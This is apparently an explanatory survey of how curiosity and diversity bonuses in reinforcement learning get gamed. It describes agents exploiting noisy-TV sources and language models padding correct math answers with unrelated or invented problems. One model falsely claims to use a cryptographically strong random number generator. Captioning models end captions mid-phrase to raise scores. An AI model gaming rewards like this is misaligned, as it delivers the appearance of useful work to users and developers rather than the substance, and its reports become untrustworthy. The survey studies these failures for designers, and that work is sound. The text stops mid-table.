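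In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues describe an agent that exploited a prediction-error bonus by shooting. The bonus rewarded hard-to-predict changes in the view, and the standard set of actions in their 3D mazes included firing a weapon. The agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. In mazes with no task reward, it scored 72 for area covered, compared with 191 for an agent with no bonus. When the researchers removed the firing action, the agent found another exploit. It tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures, where they think a small movement changed the view most. Its score rose only to 87, while the agent with no bonus scored 217.

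Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that noise can distract RND agents, although RND was supposed to be safe from it. In a simple grid world, they added an action that filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, they added one that replaced the next frame with random photographs. RND agents performed poorly in all three. RND doesn't reward randomness in what happens next, because its target network gives a fixed output for each image. But the predictor still has to learn that output, so an agent with a large enough supply of unfamiliar images can keep earning the bonus.

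Those images were technically new, so the RND formula worked as written, but the agent still gamed it because the designer wanted it to find new places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested a bonus for disagreement among several forward models. This disagreement should fade for random events, because the models should all learn to predict the same average outcome. The bonus worked in the grid world but failed in the video games, where the noise was far more varied.

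A novelty bonus can trap an agent even in an unmodified game. In *Bank Heist*, the player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to new random positions whenever the car leaves a maze and re-enters. An agent rewarded only for prediction error kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither where the banks would appear nor when the dynamite would explode. It explored the maze at first, then gamed the bonus by repeating this loop.

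### Predicting the noise

The most direct remedy for an unpredictable source is to estimate how unpredictable it is. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave the forward model a second output that predicts the variance of the next observation, and subtracted that variance from the squared error. Once the model has learned the odds of the fair coin, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so the bonus is zero. In the grid world, agents with this bonus explored almost as well with the television as without it. They greatly outperformed ordinary prediction-error agents in the two video games with added noise.

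The method can fail if its settings are wrong. One setting controls how readily the model treats an error as noise. At a setting of 0.1, agents in the grid world visited 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. At a setting of 1, they visited 85 without it and 5 with it. A designer who tuned the agent without the television would have little warning of the drop to 5. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which is where an exploring agent needs them.

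Later tests were less favourable to this remedy. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trained models on pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random. For about the first 400 steps, the noise-predicting method gave larger bonuses for the random pairs, so an agent would have favoured them.

### Paying for learning progress

Another remedy is to reward the agent for improvements in its model's predictions instead of for errors. If the model's error on an event was e before an update and e′ after it, learning progress is e − e′. The agent is rewarded for exploring a corridor only while the model is learning it, and should never be rewarded for watching a coin being flipped, because practice doesn't improve the predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in 1991, soon after the television problem became apparent.

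Measuring a model's improvement on the data it just learned from can reward an agent even when the model's predictions of new data haven't improved. Suppose the model gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, sees heads, and raises its prediction to 0.55. Its error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent receives a reward of 0.05, even though the model is no better at predicting the next flip. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) make the related criticism that the error after one update is a noisy estimate of the error that will remain when learning is complete. They train a separate network, the critic, to estimate that remaining error, and reward the agent by how much the current error exceeds the estimate. The critic only has to learn how hard an event is to predict, which is easier than learning to predict it.

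In a grid world with both learnable and random transitions, this method produced a more accurate forward model in less time than bonuses based on prediction error, visit counts or RND. The test was deliberately small and left out methods that compare several forward models.

Hou and colleagues tested learning progress on harder problems. They update the forward model at intervals and train a second network to predict how large the previous version's error would have been. The bonus equals this predicted error minus the current version's error on a new observation. This avoids the coin problem above, because the model hasn't yet trained on the observation that determines the bonus.

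One test used *Mountain Car*, a simulation of a car in a valley, with three rewards placed at random. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and returned a random observation. The table shows how much of the car's range of positions and speeds the agents covered with six of the seven bonuses tested.

| What earns the bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
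|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance in steps from earlier states | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced coverage least for agents using learning progress, but agents using three of the other five bonuses in the table covered more ground without noise. A designer who knows that the environment contains no random source may therefore do better with another bonus. Learning progress's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each result is an average of five runs and the learning-progress runs had a standard deviation of almost 15 percentage points.

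Results in other environments were similar. In a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, the learning-progress agent reached the most states when one wall displayed static (1,434) and when standing still brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without either distraction, the method that measures distance in steps reached the most, with 1,276. In *Space Invaders*, the learning-progress agent's score fell by only 3.9% when idle actions produced random photographs, while the method that rewards differences between successive states, the strongest in the unmodified game, lost its entire score.

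### Measuring novelty by what the agent can reach

Savinov and colleagues designed their own bonus around a weakness of the television exploit, which is that changing the channel takes almost no effort. The picture after a channel change may look completely different, but it is only one step away from the picture before. Their method rewards observations that take many steps to reach:

1. The agent starts each episode with an empty memory.
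2. At each step, a trained network compares the current observation with those in memory and estimates whether the agent could get from one to the other within a few steps, typically five.
3. If the current observation seems out of reach of everything in memory, the agent earns a larger bonus.
4. If the bonus exceeds a threshold, the observation goes into memory, so staying near it no longer counts as novel.

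This addressed the shooting exploit, because a view with a shot fired is only one step from the view before it. In the mazes with no task reward, the agent scored 475 for area covered, compared with 72 for the prediction-error agent. On a difficult task that gave a reward of 10 each time the agent reached a goal, it averaged 24.7, compared with 11.2 for the prediction-error agent and 8.6 for an agent with no bonus.

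Savinov and colleagues then covered a quarter of the agent's view with a television whose static changed only when the agent took a special action. The reachability agent's average fell to 11.3, and the prediction-error agent's fell to 5.7, slightly below the 6.1 of the agent with no bonus. Gaming doesn't explain all of this loss. An agent whose bonus depended only on its true position on the map, which the television couldn't affect, also saw its average fall, from 54.3 to 35.4. The television apparently makes the task harder in other ways, perhaps by hiding part of the view and adding a useless action. Comparisons with and without noise, including those by Hou and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much of the damage comes from the bonus.

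The reachability network can also make mistakes because it estimates distance from images. Hou and colleagues tested a newer method that also measures novelty by the number of steps between observations. In the digit experiment, it kept giving random transitions a larger bonus, and in *Mountain Car* it lost about a third of its coverage. Such methods can mistake random images for distant places until the agent has seen enough of them to learn otherwise.

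### Fading the bonus out

The remedies above try to measure novelty more accurately. Another remedy is to fade the bonus out, which addresses the trade-off between an endless loop and a goal that gives its reward only once. It would also suit the agent that kept jumping over skulls after it had run out of easy points. *Goal Hijacking* recommends bonuses that run out, such as one that falls with the number of visits. A 1/√n bonus never fully runs out, because its total keeps growing, but the bonus per visit approaches zero.

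A bonus based on prediction error may not fade by itself. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that bonuses which don't distinguish randomness from the agent's lack of knowledge are not guaranteed to shrink as the agent learns. A designer can make the bonus fade by reducing β on a schedule. In the earlier example, halving the bonus makes the loop worth the same as an adjacent goal, and any further cut makes the goal worth more. But if the bonus fades before the agent has found the goal, the agent loses its reason to keep looking.

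*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for adjusting the bonus's weight according to how well the bonus correlates with later task rewards. It warns that a badly chosen fixed weight can make an agent perform worse than it would with task rewards alone, and that clipping or rescaling the bonus doesn't show whether it helps with the task. But an adaptive weight has a similar weakness to a schedule, because there is nothing to compare the bonus with until the agent earns its first task reward, and a hard game requires the most exploration before then.

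Even a novelty bonus that fades can favour watching random noise over learning about the environment. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this for a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. The other keeps the display running, with random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. In this second mode, the agent can't learn that the alarm will never ring just by waiting, because it could still ring after any period of silence.

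The display has only four possible outputs, so the count bonus for each one steadily shrinks. Even so, over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the total count bonus chooses the display, because seeing four outputs yields a larger total than seeing mostly one. The optimal policy also chooses the display under two rewards for surprising observations, at every discount below 1. The proof concerns the best possible policy under each reward, so a better learning algorithm would not help.

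Viteri and colleagues also identify rewards that avoid this failure. One is the undiscounted total of the information the agent gains about which possible world it is in. If the list of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each some probability, a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always earns more reward. This reward is difficult to compute because the agent must keep track of its beliefs about how the world works, which Hou and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and hard to scale to visual environments such as Atari games. They propose learning progress as a substitute that takes less computation, but their proof that it tracks information gain relies on simplifying assumptions about the noise.

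## What do language models do when paid for unusual answers?

A language model trained for quality alone tends to repeat itself. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on everyday chat requests with ordinary GRPO. Training raised the share of its answers that a judge model preferred to a reference model's from 31.9% to 48.7%, but reduced the average number of distinct answers in ten attempts at an open-ended prompt from 5.28 to 2.08. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a model trained the same way named Tokyo 97 of the 100 times it was asked to recommend a city.

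Developers usually add diversity rewards on top of a quality score, so nonsense alone earns little. The easiest way to exploit them is to satisfy the quality check first and then earn the diversity reward with something else.

### Measuring how unusual an answer is

The strategy-based method in *Rewarding the Rare* divides each attempt's advantage by f^α, where f is the number of attempts that share its plan. Hu and colleagues score models by averaging pass@k over every k up to a limit. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, a Qwen model trained this way scored 0.160 for k up to 64, compared with 0.131 for the original model and 0.116 after ordinary GRPO. But on mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with k up to 256, it only matched the original model, at 0.291.

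The formula also divides the penalties for wrong attempts. With α at 1, a wrong attempt that shares its plan with three others gets a quarter of its penalty, while one with a unique plan gets the full penalty. The largest penalties therefore go to unusual failures, which discourages some of the exploration the method is supposed to encourage.

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, uses a trained classifier that decides whether two answers are equivalent:

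reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from this one

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score. The other two jokes keep their full scores. With this reward, the Llama model gave 5.49 distinct answers in ten attempts, and the judge preferred its answers 55.2% of the time. On competition mathematics, DARLING raised a small Qwen model's average pass@1 to 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and its pass@128 to 61.0%, compared with 53.4%.

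Some of the added variety is questionable. When Li and colleagues asked a larger Llama model to pick a number between 1 and 100, it chose 53 all four times. After DARLING training it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of the four answers it said that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which it did not have. The model that scored quality may also have favoured elaborate answers, so the diversity reward may not be the cause.

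Another way to measure difference is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, store the embeddings of earlier answers to each prompt, along with those of the current group. A correct answer earns

bonus = 1 − its highest similarity to any stored answer

and a wrong answer earns no bonus. Because the memory carries over between batches, a strategy can't earn the full bonus every time it appears.

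ExTra adds the bonus after GRPO has computed the advantages. If every answer in a group is correct, those advantages are all zero, and the bonus supplies the whole training signal. If the bonus were added to the reward first, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify tiny differences in novelty. Li and colleagues ran into a similar problem with DARLING, and removing the division raised its count of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49. On six mathematics benchmarks, ExTra's novelty bonus alone raised a small Qwen model's average pass@1 from 47.1% to 51.1% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%.

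The remaining design rewards answers that would have surprised an earlier version of the model. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The surprise of each token (a word or part of a word) is −log p, where p is the probability that the frozen copy gave it. An answer's novelty score is the average over its 100 most surprising tokens, and a correct answer earns

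reward = verifier's reward + 0.1 × z

Here z is how many standard deviations the answer's score is above the average for correct answers to the same problem, clipped to between −2 and 2, so a correct answer can gain or lose at most 0.2. Because the copy is frozen, the standard for novelty doesn't change as the model learns.

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard olympiad mathematics problems, allowing 32 attempts at each. The model solved 36 problems when trained with the bonus and 29 when trained without it. This is weak evidence of a gain, because the figures imply that 16 problems were solved only with the bonus and 9 only without it. If the bonus made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

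The bonus had a clearer effect on how the model reasoned. Ordinary training cut the number of tentative hypotheses per solution from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number of times the model abandoned an approach from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, the model proposed hypotheses at about 60% of the original rate and abandoned approaches as often as it originally had. Accuracy on one of the training puzzles, *Bridges*, fell from 79.5% without the bonus to 46.0% with it, but accuracy was higher with the bonus on two of the other three puzzles.

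### Padding a correct answer

The clearest case of gaming comes from Chen and colleagues. Their reward treats the embedding of each answer as an arrow and measures the volume that a group of arrows spans:

total reward = sum of the quality scores + α × log det(L)

L is a table of similarities between the answers, and det is its determinant, which equals the square of that volume. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. In practice, Chen and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of the table so that near-duplicates don't send the logarithm towards minus infinity.

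The researchers chose volume because a model can exploit a simpler measure, the average distance between answers, by producing a few widely separated clusters. When they used average distance in the city test, the model recommended New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times. With volume, it named eleven cities, although Budapest still made up 45 of the 100 recommendations.

The volume measure could also be exploited. Chen and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics problems with a quality score that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text that made its response look different from the others.

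In one example, the model was asked how many coins Gretchen has if she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins. It correctly worked out that she has 40 silver coins and 110 coins in total, and marked 110 as its final answer. It then repeated the answer and started on an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5, up to 5^2005, listing the options and beginning to work through them. This extra text moved the response's embedding away from those of the other responses.

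Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the embeddings of the problem and the response, so that text on another subject would reduce the reward. The model then padded its responses with text that resembled the problem. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days, it correctly answered 5. It then invented a second problem, about how long Bobby has to walk his dog if the dog eats seven meals, and gave 14 minutes as the answer. The new problem shared a name, a style and a kind of arithmetic with the original, but was no more useful to the person who asked than unrelated text.

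A reward model that scores the whole response did stop the padding, because irrelevant text lowers the quality score. With this reward, the method kept pass@1 close to GRPO's (76.3% compared with 76.8%) and raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2%. But the fix gives up the main advantage of checking final answers, which is that the check is simple and harder to fool than a reward model.

Li and colleagues found a second case when they replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of word sequences. They measured an answer's diversity as the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer in the group. On mathematics problems, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or by commenting on the problem's difficulty. One response continued after its final answer of 8, with headings such as "What I Learned" and "Score Prediction". In it, the model wrote that it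 was gaining confidence with three-dimensional geometry and rated how hard it had found the question. Average pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO with no diversity reward.

The same count was less harmful on chat requests, where a reward model scored the whole answer. The model's answers were similar in quality to DARLING's, but it gave only 3.59 distinct answers in ten attempts, compared with 5.49 for DARLING. The count often rewarded new wording for the same ideas.

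### What a correctness gate stops

Many designs include a correctness gate, a rule that pays the diversity bonus only for correct answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested this directly with a method called DIVER. It measures diversity either by how little an answer's wording overlaps with that of the other attempts or by the share of its formulas that no other attempt contains. The reward is

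reward = correctness + λ × clipped bonus × correctness

where correctness is 1 or 0. Clipping keeps the bonus between 0 and a fixed upper limit, and λ shrinks during training so that diversity counts most at the start.

Hu and colleagues compared giving the bonus only to correct answers with giving it to all answers or only to wrong ones. Both alternatives led to extremely long responses and a sharp fall in test accuracy. On a hard problem, a model can earn a diversity bonus far more easily than a reward for being correct, and a long response gives it more room to be different. A length penalty controlled the length, but accuracy stayed poor. Limiting the bonus to correct answers avoided both problems. A version that combined the two measures of diversity averaged 43.1% on six mathematics tests and 58.8% on three tests in other subjects, compared with 40.7% and 55.2% for a version of GRPO.

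The gate denies the bonus to wrong answers, but a model can still raise its bonus by padding a correct one. DIVER's verifier checks only the final answer against the answer key, while the bonus depends on the whole response. Suppose a correct solution contains four formulas, all of which appear in other attempts, so its formula bonus is 0. If the model adds twelve irrelevant formulas that no other attempt contains, 12 of its 16 formulas are unique and the bonus rises to 0.75. The final answer is still correct, so the gate allows the bonus. Clipping limits the gain, but padding increases the reward until the bonus reaches that limit.

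Both padding cases suggest that a gate that rewards only correct answers does not prevent padding. The answers in Chen and colleagues' examples were correct, so a gate would have rewarded them. Li and colleagues' word-sequence reward already had a gate in effect, since it multiplied diversity by a correctness score of 1 or 0, and the model still padded its answers. Some evidence suggests that DIVER's models did not pad much. A judge model ranked full responses on criteria including relevance and efficiency, and it ranked DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases.

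Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that the bonus cannot change which policy is best. It relies on rewarding changes in diversity from one token to the next, so that the rewards should cancel out over a whole response. In their own calculation, however, the diversity of the finished response remains in the total reward. Of two equally accurate policies, the more diverse one therefore receives more reward, whether its diversity comes from new methods or from padding.

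Measuring diversity only in the text before the final answer would remove the incentive for the padding in these examples, but the model could still put irrelevant text before the answer. The frozen-reference bonus has a similar weakness. It depends on only 100 tokens in responses of about 25,000, so a hundred strange words anywhere in a correct solution could raise its score, although the clip limits the benefit. A judge that groups solutions by strategy should ignore such additions, unless the model learns to make one strategy look like two.

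A gate also needs some way to tell which answers are correct. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote in place of an answer key to train models. Answers that agree with the majority earn between 0.5 and 1, and all others earn between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, an answer earns more the more its reasoning differs from the others', so novelty can never lift a minority answer above a majority one. If the majority is wrong, however, every correct answer earns a negative reward.

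Even so, the method did much better than one that rewards only agreement with the majority. After training on AIME problems from 2024, a Qwen model's pass@16 on the 2025 problems was 42.0% with the method and 18.5% with the majority reward alone. The novelty reward accounts for only a small part of this difference. When Zhou and colleagues removed it but kept two other changes that encourage variety, pass@16 was still 37.4%.

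The same weakness could affect automated red-teaming, in which developers train one model to write prompts that make another misbehave. A novelty bonus, given only when an attack succeeds, encourages the attacking model to keep looking for new attacks after it has found one that works. But the attacker could add different irrelevant text to each copy of a working prompt. Copies that still worked would look new and earn the bonus, and the developer would end up with a long list of attacks on a single flaw. Grouping attacks by the flaw they exploit would reduce the reward for each copy.

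### A tournament within the group

A diversity reward may not have the effect its designer expects, even if the model doesn't exploit it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which doesn't change the average direction of training if each answer's reward depends only on that answer. A diversity bonus breaks this condition, because an answer that differs from the others raises their bonuses as well as its own. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that GRPO then trains the model to produce answers that score higher than the others in their group, and so penalizes an answer for raising the others' rewards.

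Suppose the bonus is an answer's average distance from the other K − 1 answers in its group. The effect follows in four steps:

1. One answer moves 1 unit further from all the others, which raises its own bonus by 1.
2. Each of the other answers gains 1/(K − 1), so they gain 1 between them and the whole group gains 2.
3. GRPO in effect compares the answer with the average of the others, which leaves it a credit of 1 − 1/(K − 1).
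4. Dividing that credit by the group's gain of 2 gives the share of the bonus that survives, (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)).

In a group of two, both answers receive the same bonus, so it cancels out and GRPO trains as if there were none. The share rises to 1/3 in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight, but never reaches one half.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on opinion surveys. They asked a Qwen model to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, aiming to match how people there had answered. The reward was twice the share of real respondents who chose the same answer as the model, minus the share of the other sampled answers that were the same. The subtraction is meant to stop the model from always giving the most popular answer. In groups of two answers, it cancels out, and the model gets the most reward by always giving the most popular answer.

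The table shows the predicted effect on a question that splits people 60–40 and the measured errors on 510 questions held out of training. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each answer and the share of people who chose it. Before training, the error was 0.197.

| Answers sampled per question | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a pairwise bonus that GRPO keeps | 0 | 1/3 | 3/7 |
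| Predicted split under GRPO when people split 60–40 | 100–0 | 80–20 | 73–27 |
| Measured error after GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Measured error after Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

GRPO with groups of two left the model much further from human opinion than before training. It gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of the test questions. Larger groups reduced the error only slightly from its level before training. A simpler method whose baseline doesn't depend on the group reached an error of 0.131, so subtracting the group average did more harm than good here.

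Team-GRPO is Gao and colleagues' correction. It credits each answer with what it adds to the group:

advantage = K × (average reward of the group − average reward of the group without this answer)

The method recalculates the second average without the answer. For rewards based on pairwise comparisons, this requires no extra model calls. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the method uses an estimate from the rest of the batch. A developer who wants to keep GRPO can instead multiply a symmetric pairwise bonus by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight. No multiplier works in groups of two, because the bonus disappears completely.

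Putting more weight on diversity also doesn't fix rewards that multiply quality by distance, as DARLING's does. In a group of two equally good answers, such a reward favors neither, whether they are different or identical. If one answer is better, the distance between them only increases its lead. Gao and colleagues confirmed that rewarding diversity more heavily can then reduce it. As they raised the weight on diversity from 0.25 to 1 and then 2, the average distance between answers late in training fell from 0.193 to 0.186 and then 0.147.

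With the weight at 2, GRPO in groups of two cut the number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. The first answer scored higher under GRPO (9.04 compared with 8.51), so GRPO is better for someone who wants only one answer. In groups of eight, GRPO still gave only 3.51 distinct answers. Li and colleagues also used groups of eight, but their model's answers were slightly more varied after training than before. The tournament effect therefore doesn't always outweigh the bonus, though their reward multiplied quality directly by diversity, and they used a different model and measure of difference.

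ExTra avoids this problem because it adds the bonus after GRPO has subtracted the average. DIVER adds its bonus before that step, so it should lose part of the intended effect. Team-GRPO's correction also makes it more important to measure diversity well. Irrelevant text that makes one response differ from the others earns a pairwise bonus, just as a new method does. GRPO weakens both incentives equally and Team-GRPO restores both to full strength, so training with Team-GRPO rewards padding more strongly if the quality check covers only the last line.

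## How are inverse-frequency scores gamed?

Most of the diversity rewards above use a second model, or a comparison within the group, to estimate how unusual an answer is. Two older designs put frequency directly into the formula. One scores image captions, and the other pays people for reports that nobody can check. Both reward rarity only when an answer matches someone else's, so a string of random letters earns nothing, but agents can still game them.

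### How CIDEr weights rare phrases

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, introduced a score that compares a machine-written caption with captions people wrote for the same image. Each phrase of one to four words gets a weight:

weight = the phrase's share of the caption × log(number of images ÷ number of images whose human captions contain the phrase)

In a set of 5,000 images, the logarithm is 8.5 for a phrase people used for only one image, 0.69 for a phrase they used for half the images, and 0 for a phrase they used for all of them. CIDEr treats a caption's weights as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between it and the vector for each human caption. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if the captions share no weighted phrase. The final score averages these cosines over the human captions and the four phrase lengths.

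A matching phrase appears in both vectors, so its weight is in effect squared, and a match on the rarest phrase counts about 150 times as much as a match on the common one. But the cosine can't exceed 1, which limits how much any phrase can raise the score. A rare phrase that nobody used for this image lowers the score, because it turns the caption's vector away from those of the human captions.

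The rarity weight makes the score more accurate. Vedantam and colleagues asked people which of two captions was more similar to human descriptions. With 48 human captions per image, CIDEr picked the same caption as people did 84% of the time, and it was significantly less accurate without the rarity weight.

### The gaming its designers expected

Vedantam and colleagues expected developers to optimize captions for the score, so they also proposed a more robust version, CIDEr-D. It has three changes:

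1. The original reduced "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" to "fish", so a caption with the wrong form of a word lost nothing. CIDEr-D compares the words as written.
2. Long captions that repeated words the model was confident about could score higher. CIDEr-D multiplies each comparison by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between the two captions in words.
3. A model could still repeat confident words until its caption was the right length. CIDEr-D therefore clips the count of each phrase to the number of times it occurs in the human caption.

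For example, suppose a human caption contains "eagle" and "branch", a model's caption contains "eagle" and "rope", and all three words have equal weight. The cosine for single words is 0.50. If the model writes "eagle" three times, its arrow turns towards the matching word, and the cosine rises to 0.67. With clipping, only one "eagle" counts as a match, but all three still lengthen the model's arrow, so the result falls to 0.22.

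Repetition raises the score here even though the words have equal weights, so the rarity weight isn't the cause. BLEU, an older score that counts matching phrases without weighting them by rarity, already needed a similar clip to stop a caption of "the the the" from getting full credit.

### Captions that stop mid-phrase

Models trained on the score have also exploited it by ending captions mid-phrase. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (2018), Guo, Chang and colleagues trained captioning models by reinforcement learning with CIDEr as the reward. In one model, 46.4% of captions ended in a fragment such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". The caption "a tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1, compared with the model's average of 101.8.

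A stronger model scored 109.3 on a public test with 40 human captions per image, although 72.7% of its captions had broken endings. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) measured human performance on that test by scoring one extra human caption per image against the others. The human captions scored 0.910, or 91.0 on Guo and colleagues' scale. The model also beat the human captions on BLEU, 61.9 to 47.1.

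These fragments are made of some of the most common English words, so the model isn't being rewarded for rarity. They can still raise the score because human captions contain sequences such as "skateboard on a", and clipping doesn't remove a fragment that the human caption also contains. CIDEr-D's length penalty also encourages adding them. A caption four words shorter than the human caption keeps 80% of its score against that caption, and one two words shorter keeps 95%, so adding "with a" can raise the score even if it matches nothing.

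The rarity weight may explain why the model stops before the noun. Suppose the vector for a caption's single words has length 10. Adding a wrong noun with a weight of 8.5 would reduce the cosine by 24%, while adding an unmatched common word with a weight of 0.69 would reduce it by only 0.2%. When the model can't reliably predict what the skateboard is on, ending with "on a" therefore risks a much smaller drop in score than guessing the noun.

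Guo and colleagues removed the broken endings and scored the captions again. For the stronger model, CIDEr and BLEU both fell by 4.6%, so the fragments had raised BLEU, which has no rarity weight, just as much as CIDEr. For the simpler model, CIDEr fell by 5.6% and BLEU by 2.9%, so the rarity weight may have had some effect. Training a model on CIDEr without the weight would show whether it did, but they didn't test this.

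To fix this, the researchers let the model choose only words that completed a three- or four-word sequence found at least five times in the training captions. This cut the number of possible next words from more than 9,000 to 56 on average and eliminated the broken endings. In 1,000 comparisons, volunteers preferred the restricted model's caption 400 times and the original model's 251 times, and rated them about the same 349 times. The restricted model also repeated fewer captions from the training set, even though it could no longer use rare sequences.

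### Paying people to agree

Peer prediction methods pay people for honest reports when nobody can check the answers, by comparing each person's report with someone else's. The simplest version pays a fixed amount for a match, which encourages people with unusual experiences to hide them. Suppose 90% of buyers find a product good and 10% find it faulty. A buyer with a faulty one may still think there is a 70% chance that the next buyer's was good, and so expect to earn more by reporting "good".

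*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) corrects this by paying 1/R for a match on an answer, where R is the share of past reports that gave that answer. The organizer publishes these shares. If 90% of past reports were "good" and 10% were "faulty", a match on "good" pays 1.11 and a match on "faulty" pays 10. Someone who knows only the published shares expects to earn 1 from either answer, so guessing has no advantage.

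The table shows what buyers can expect if everyone else is honest. It assumes that a buyer with a faulty product thinks there is a 30% chance the next buyer's product is faulty too, and that a buyer with a good product puts that chance at about 8%.

| What the buyer found | Expected pay for "good" | Expected pay for "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| Faulty | 0.78 | 3.00 |

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing only their own answer. In general, this requires a person's observation to raise their estimate of the honest answer's frequency by a larger factor than their estimate of any other answer's frequency. The published shares must also be close to what people believe the shares to be.

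In this example, buyers earn the most by reporting honestly only if the published share of "faulty" is between about 0.08 and 0.30. If it is lower, even buyers with good products earn more by reporting "faulty", and if it is higher, even buyers with faulty products earn more by reporting "good". Faltings and colleagues show that such lies can help by moving the published shares towards the truth if people's beliefs are more accurate than those shares, but warn that they often end with everyone giving the same answer whatever they observed. Training methods that divide by logged probabilities are similarly sensitive to small denominators.

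### Why colluding on the rare answer pays

Honest buyers in this example earn an average of 1.22 per report. If they all agree to say "good", they earn 1.11, so dividing by frequency makes collusion on the common answer unprofitable. But if they all agree to say "faulty", each earns 10, about eight times the honest amount. This agreement is also an equilibrium, because anyone who breaks it matches nobody and earns nothing.

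The rarity weight creates the incentive to collude, and the gap between collusive and honest rewards widens as the rare answer becomes rarer. The average reward for honest answers cannot exceed the number of possible answers, which is 2 here, whereas colluding on an answer with a share of one in 1,000 yields 1,000.

The premium shrinks as colluders exploit it, because their reports raise the published share. After 1,000 past reports, another 1,000 reports of "faulty" would raise that answer's share from 0.10 to 0.55 and cut its payment to 1.82. The colluders could then switch to "good". By always choosing the answer with the smaller share, they would earn at least 2 per report, and the published shares would drift towards 50–50 whatever the quality of the products.

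Faltings and colleagues assume that participants don't collude. They also describe keeping payments within a fixed range by multiplying them all by the smallest share. A match would then pay 0.11 or 1 instead of 1.11 or 10. This limits the organizer's costs, but colluding on the rare answer still pays about eight times as much as honesty.

### Do people collude?

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each round, every player secretly received a candy from the same house, which gave out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time. Players then reported which candy they got. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier reports.

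In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds. Two matching reports of M&M's paid $1.50, two matching reports of gummy bears paid $1.20, and a mismatch paid $0.10 or $0.30. M&M's were slightly rarer, at 45% of candies. The ratio between the two matching payments was 1.25, close to the 1.22 that 1/p would give, although the payments were not calculated that way. If everyone reported honestly, players could expect $0.91 a round.

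The share of games in which everyone always reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. The table compares this version with one that paid $1.50 for either match, and with two repaired versions for groups of four.

| Payment rule | Games that ended in the main form of collusion | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Matches pay, M&M's pay more | About 46% | 5% or less |
| Matches pay, both candies pay the same | 36% | Under 4% |
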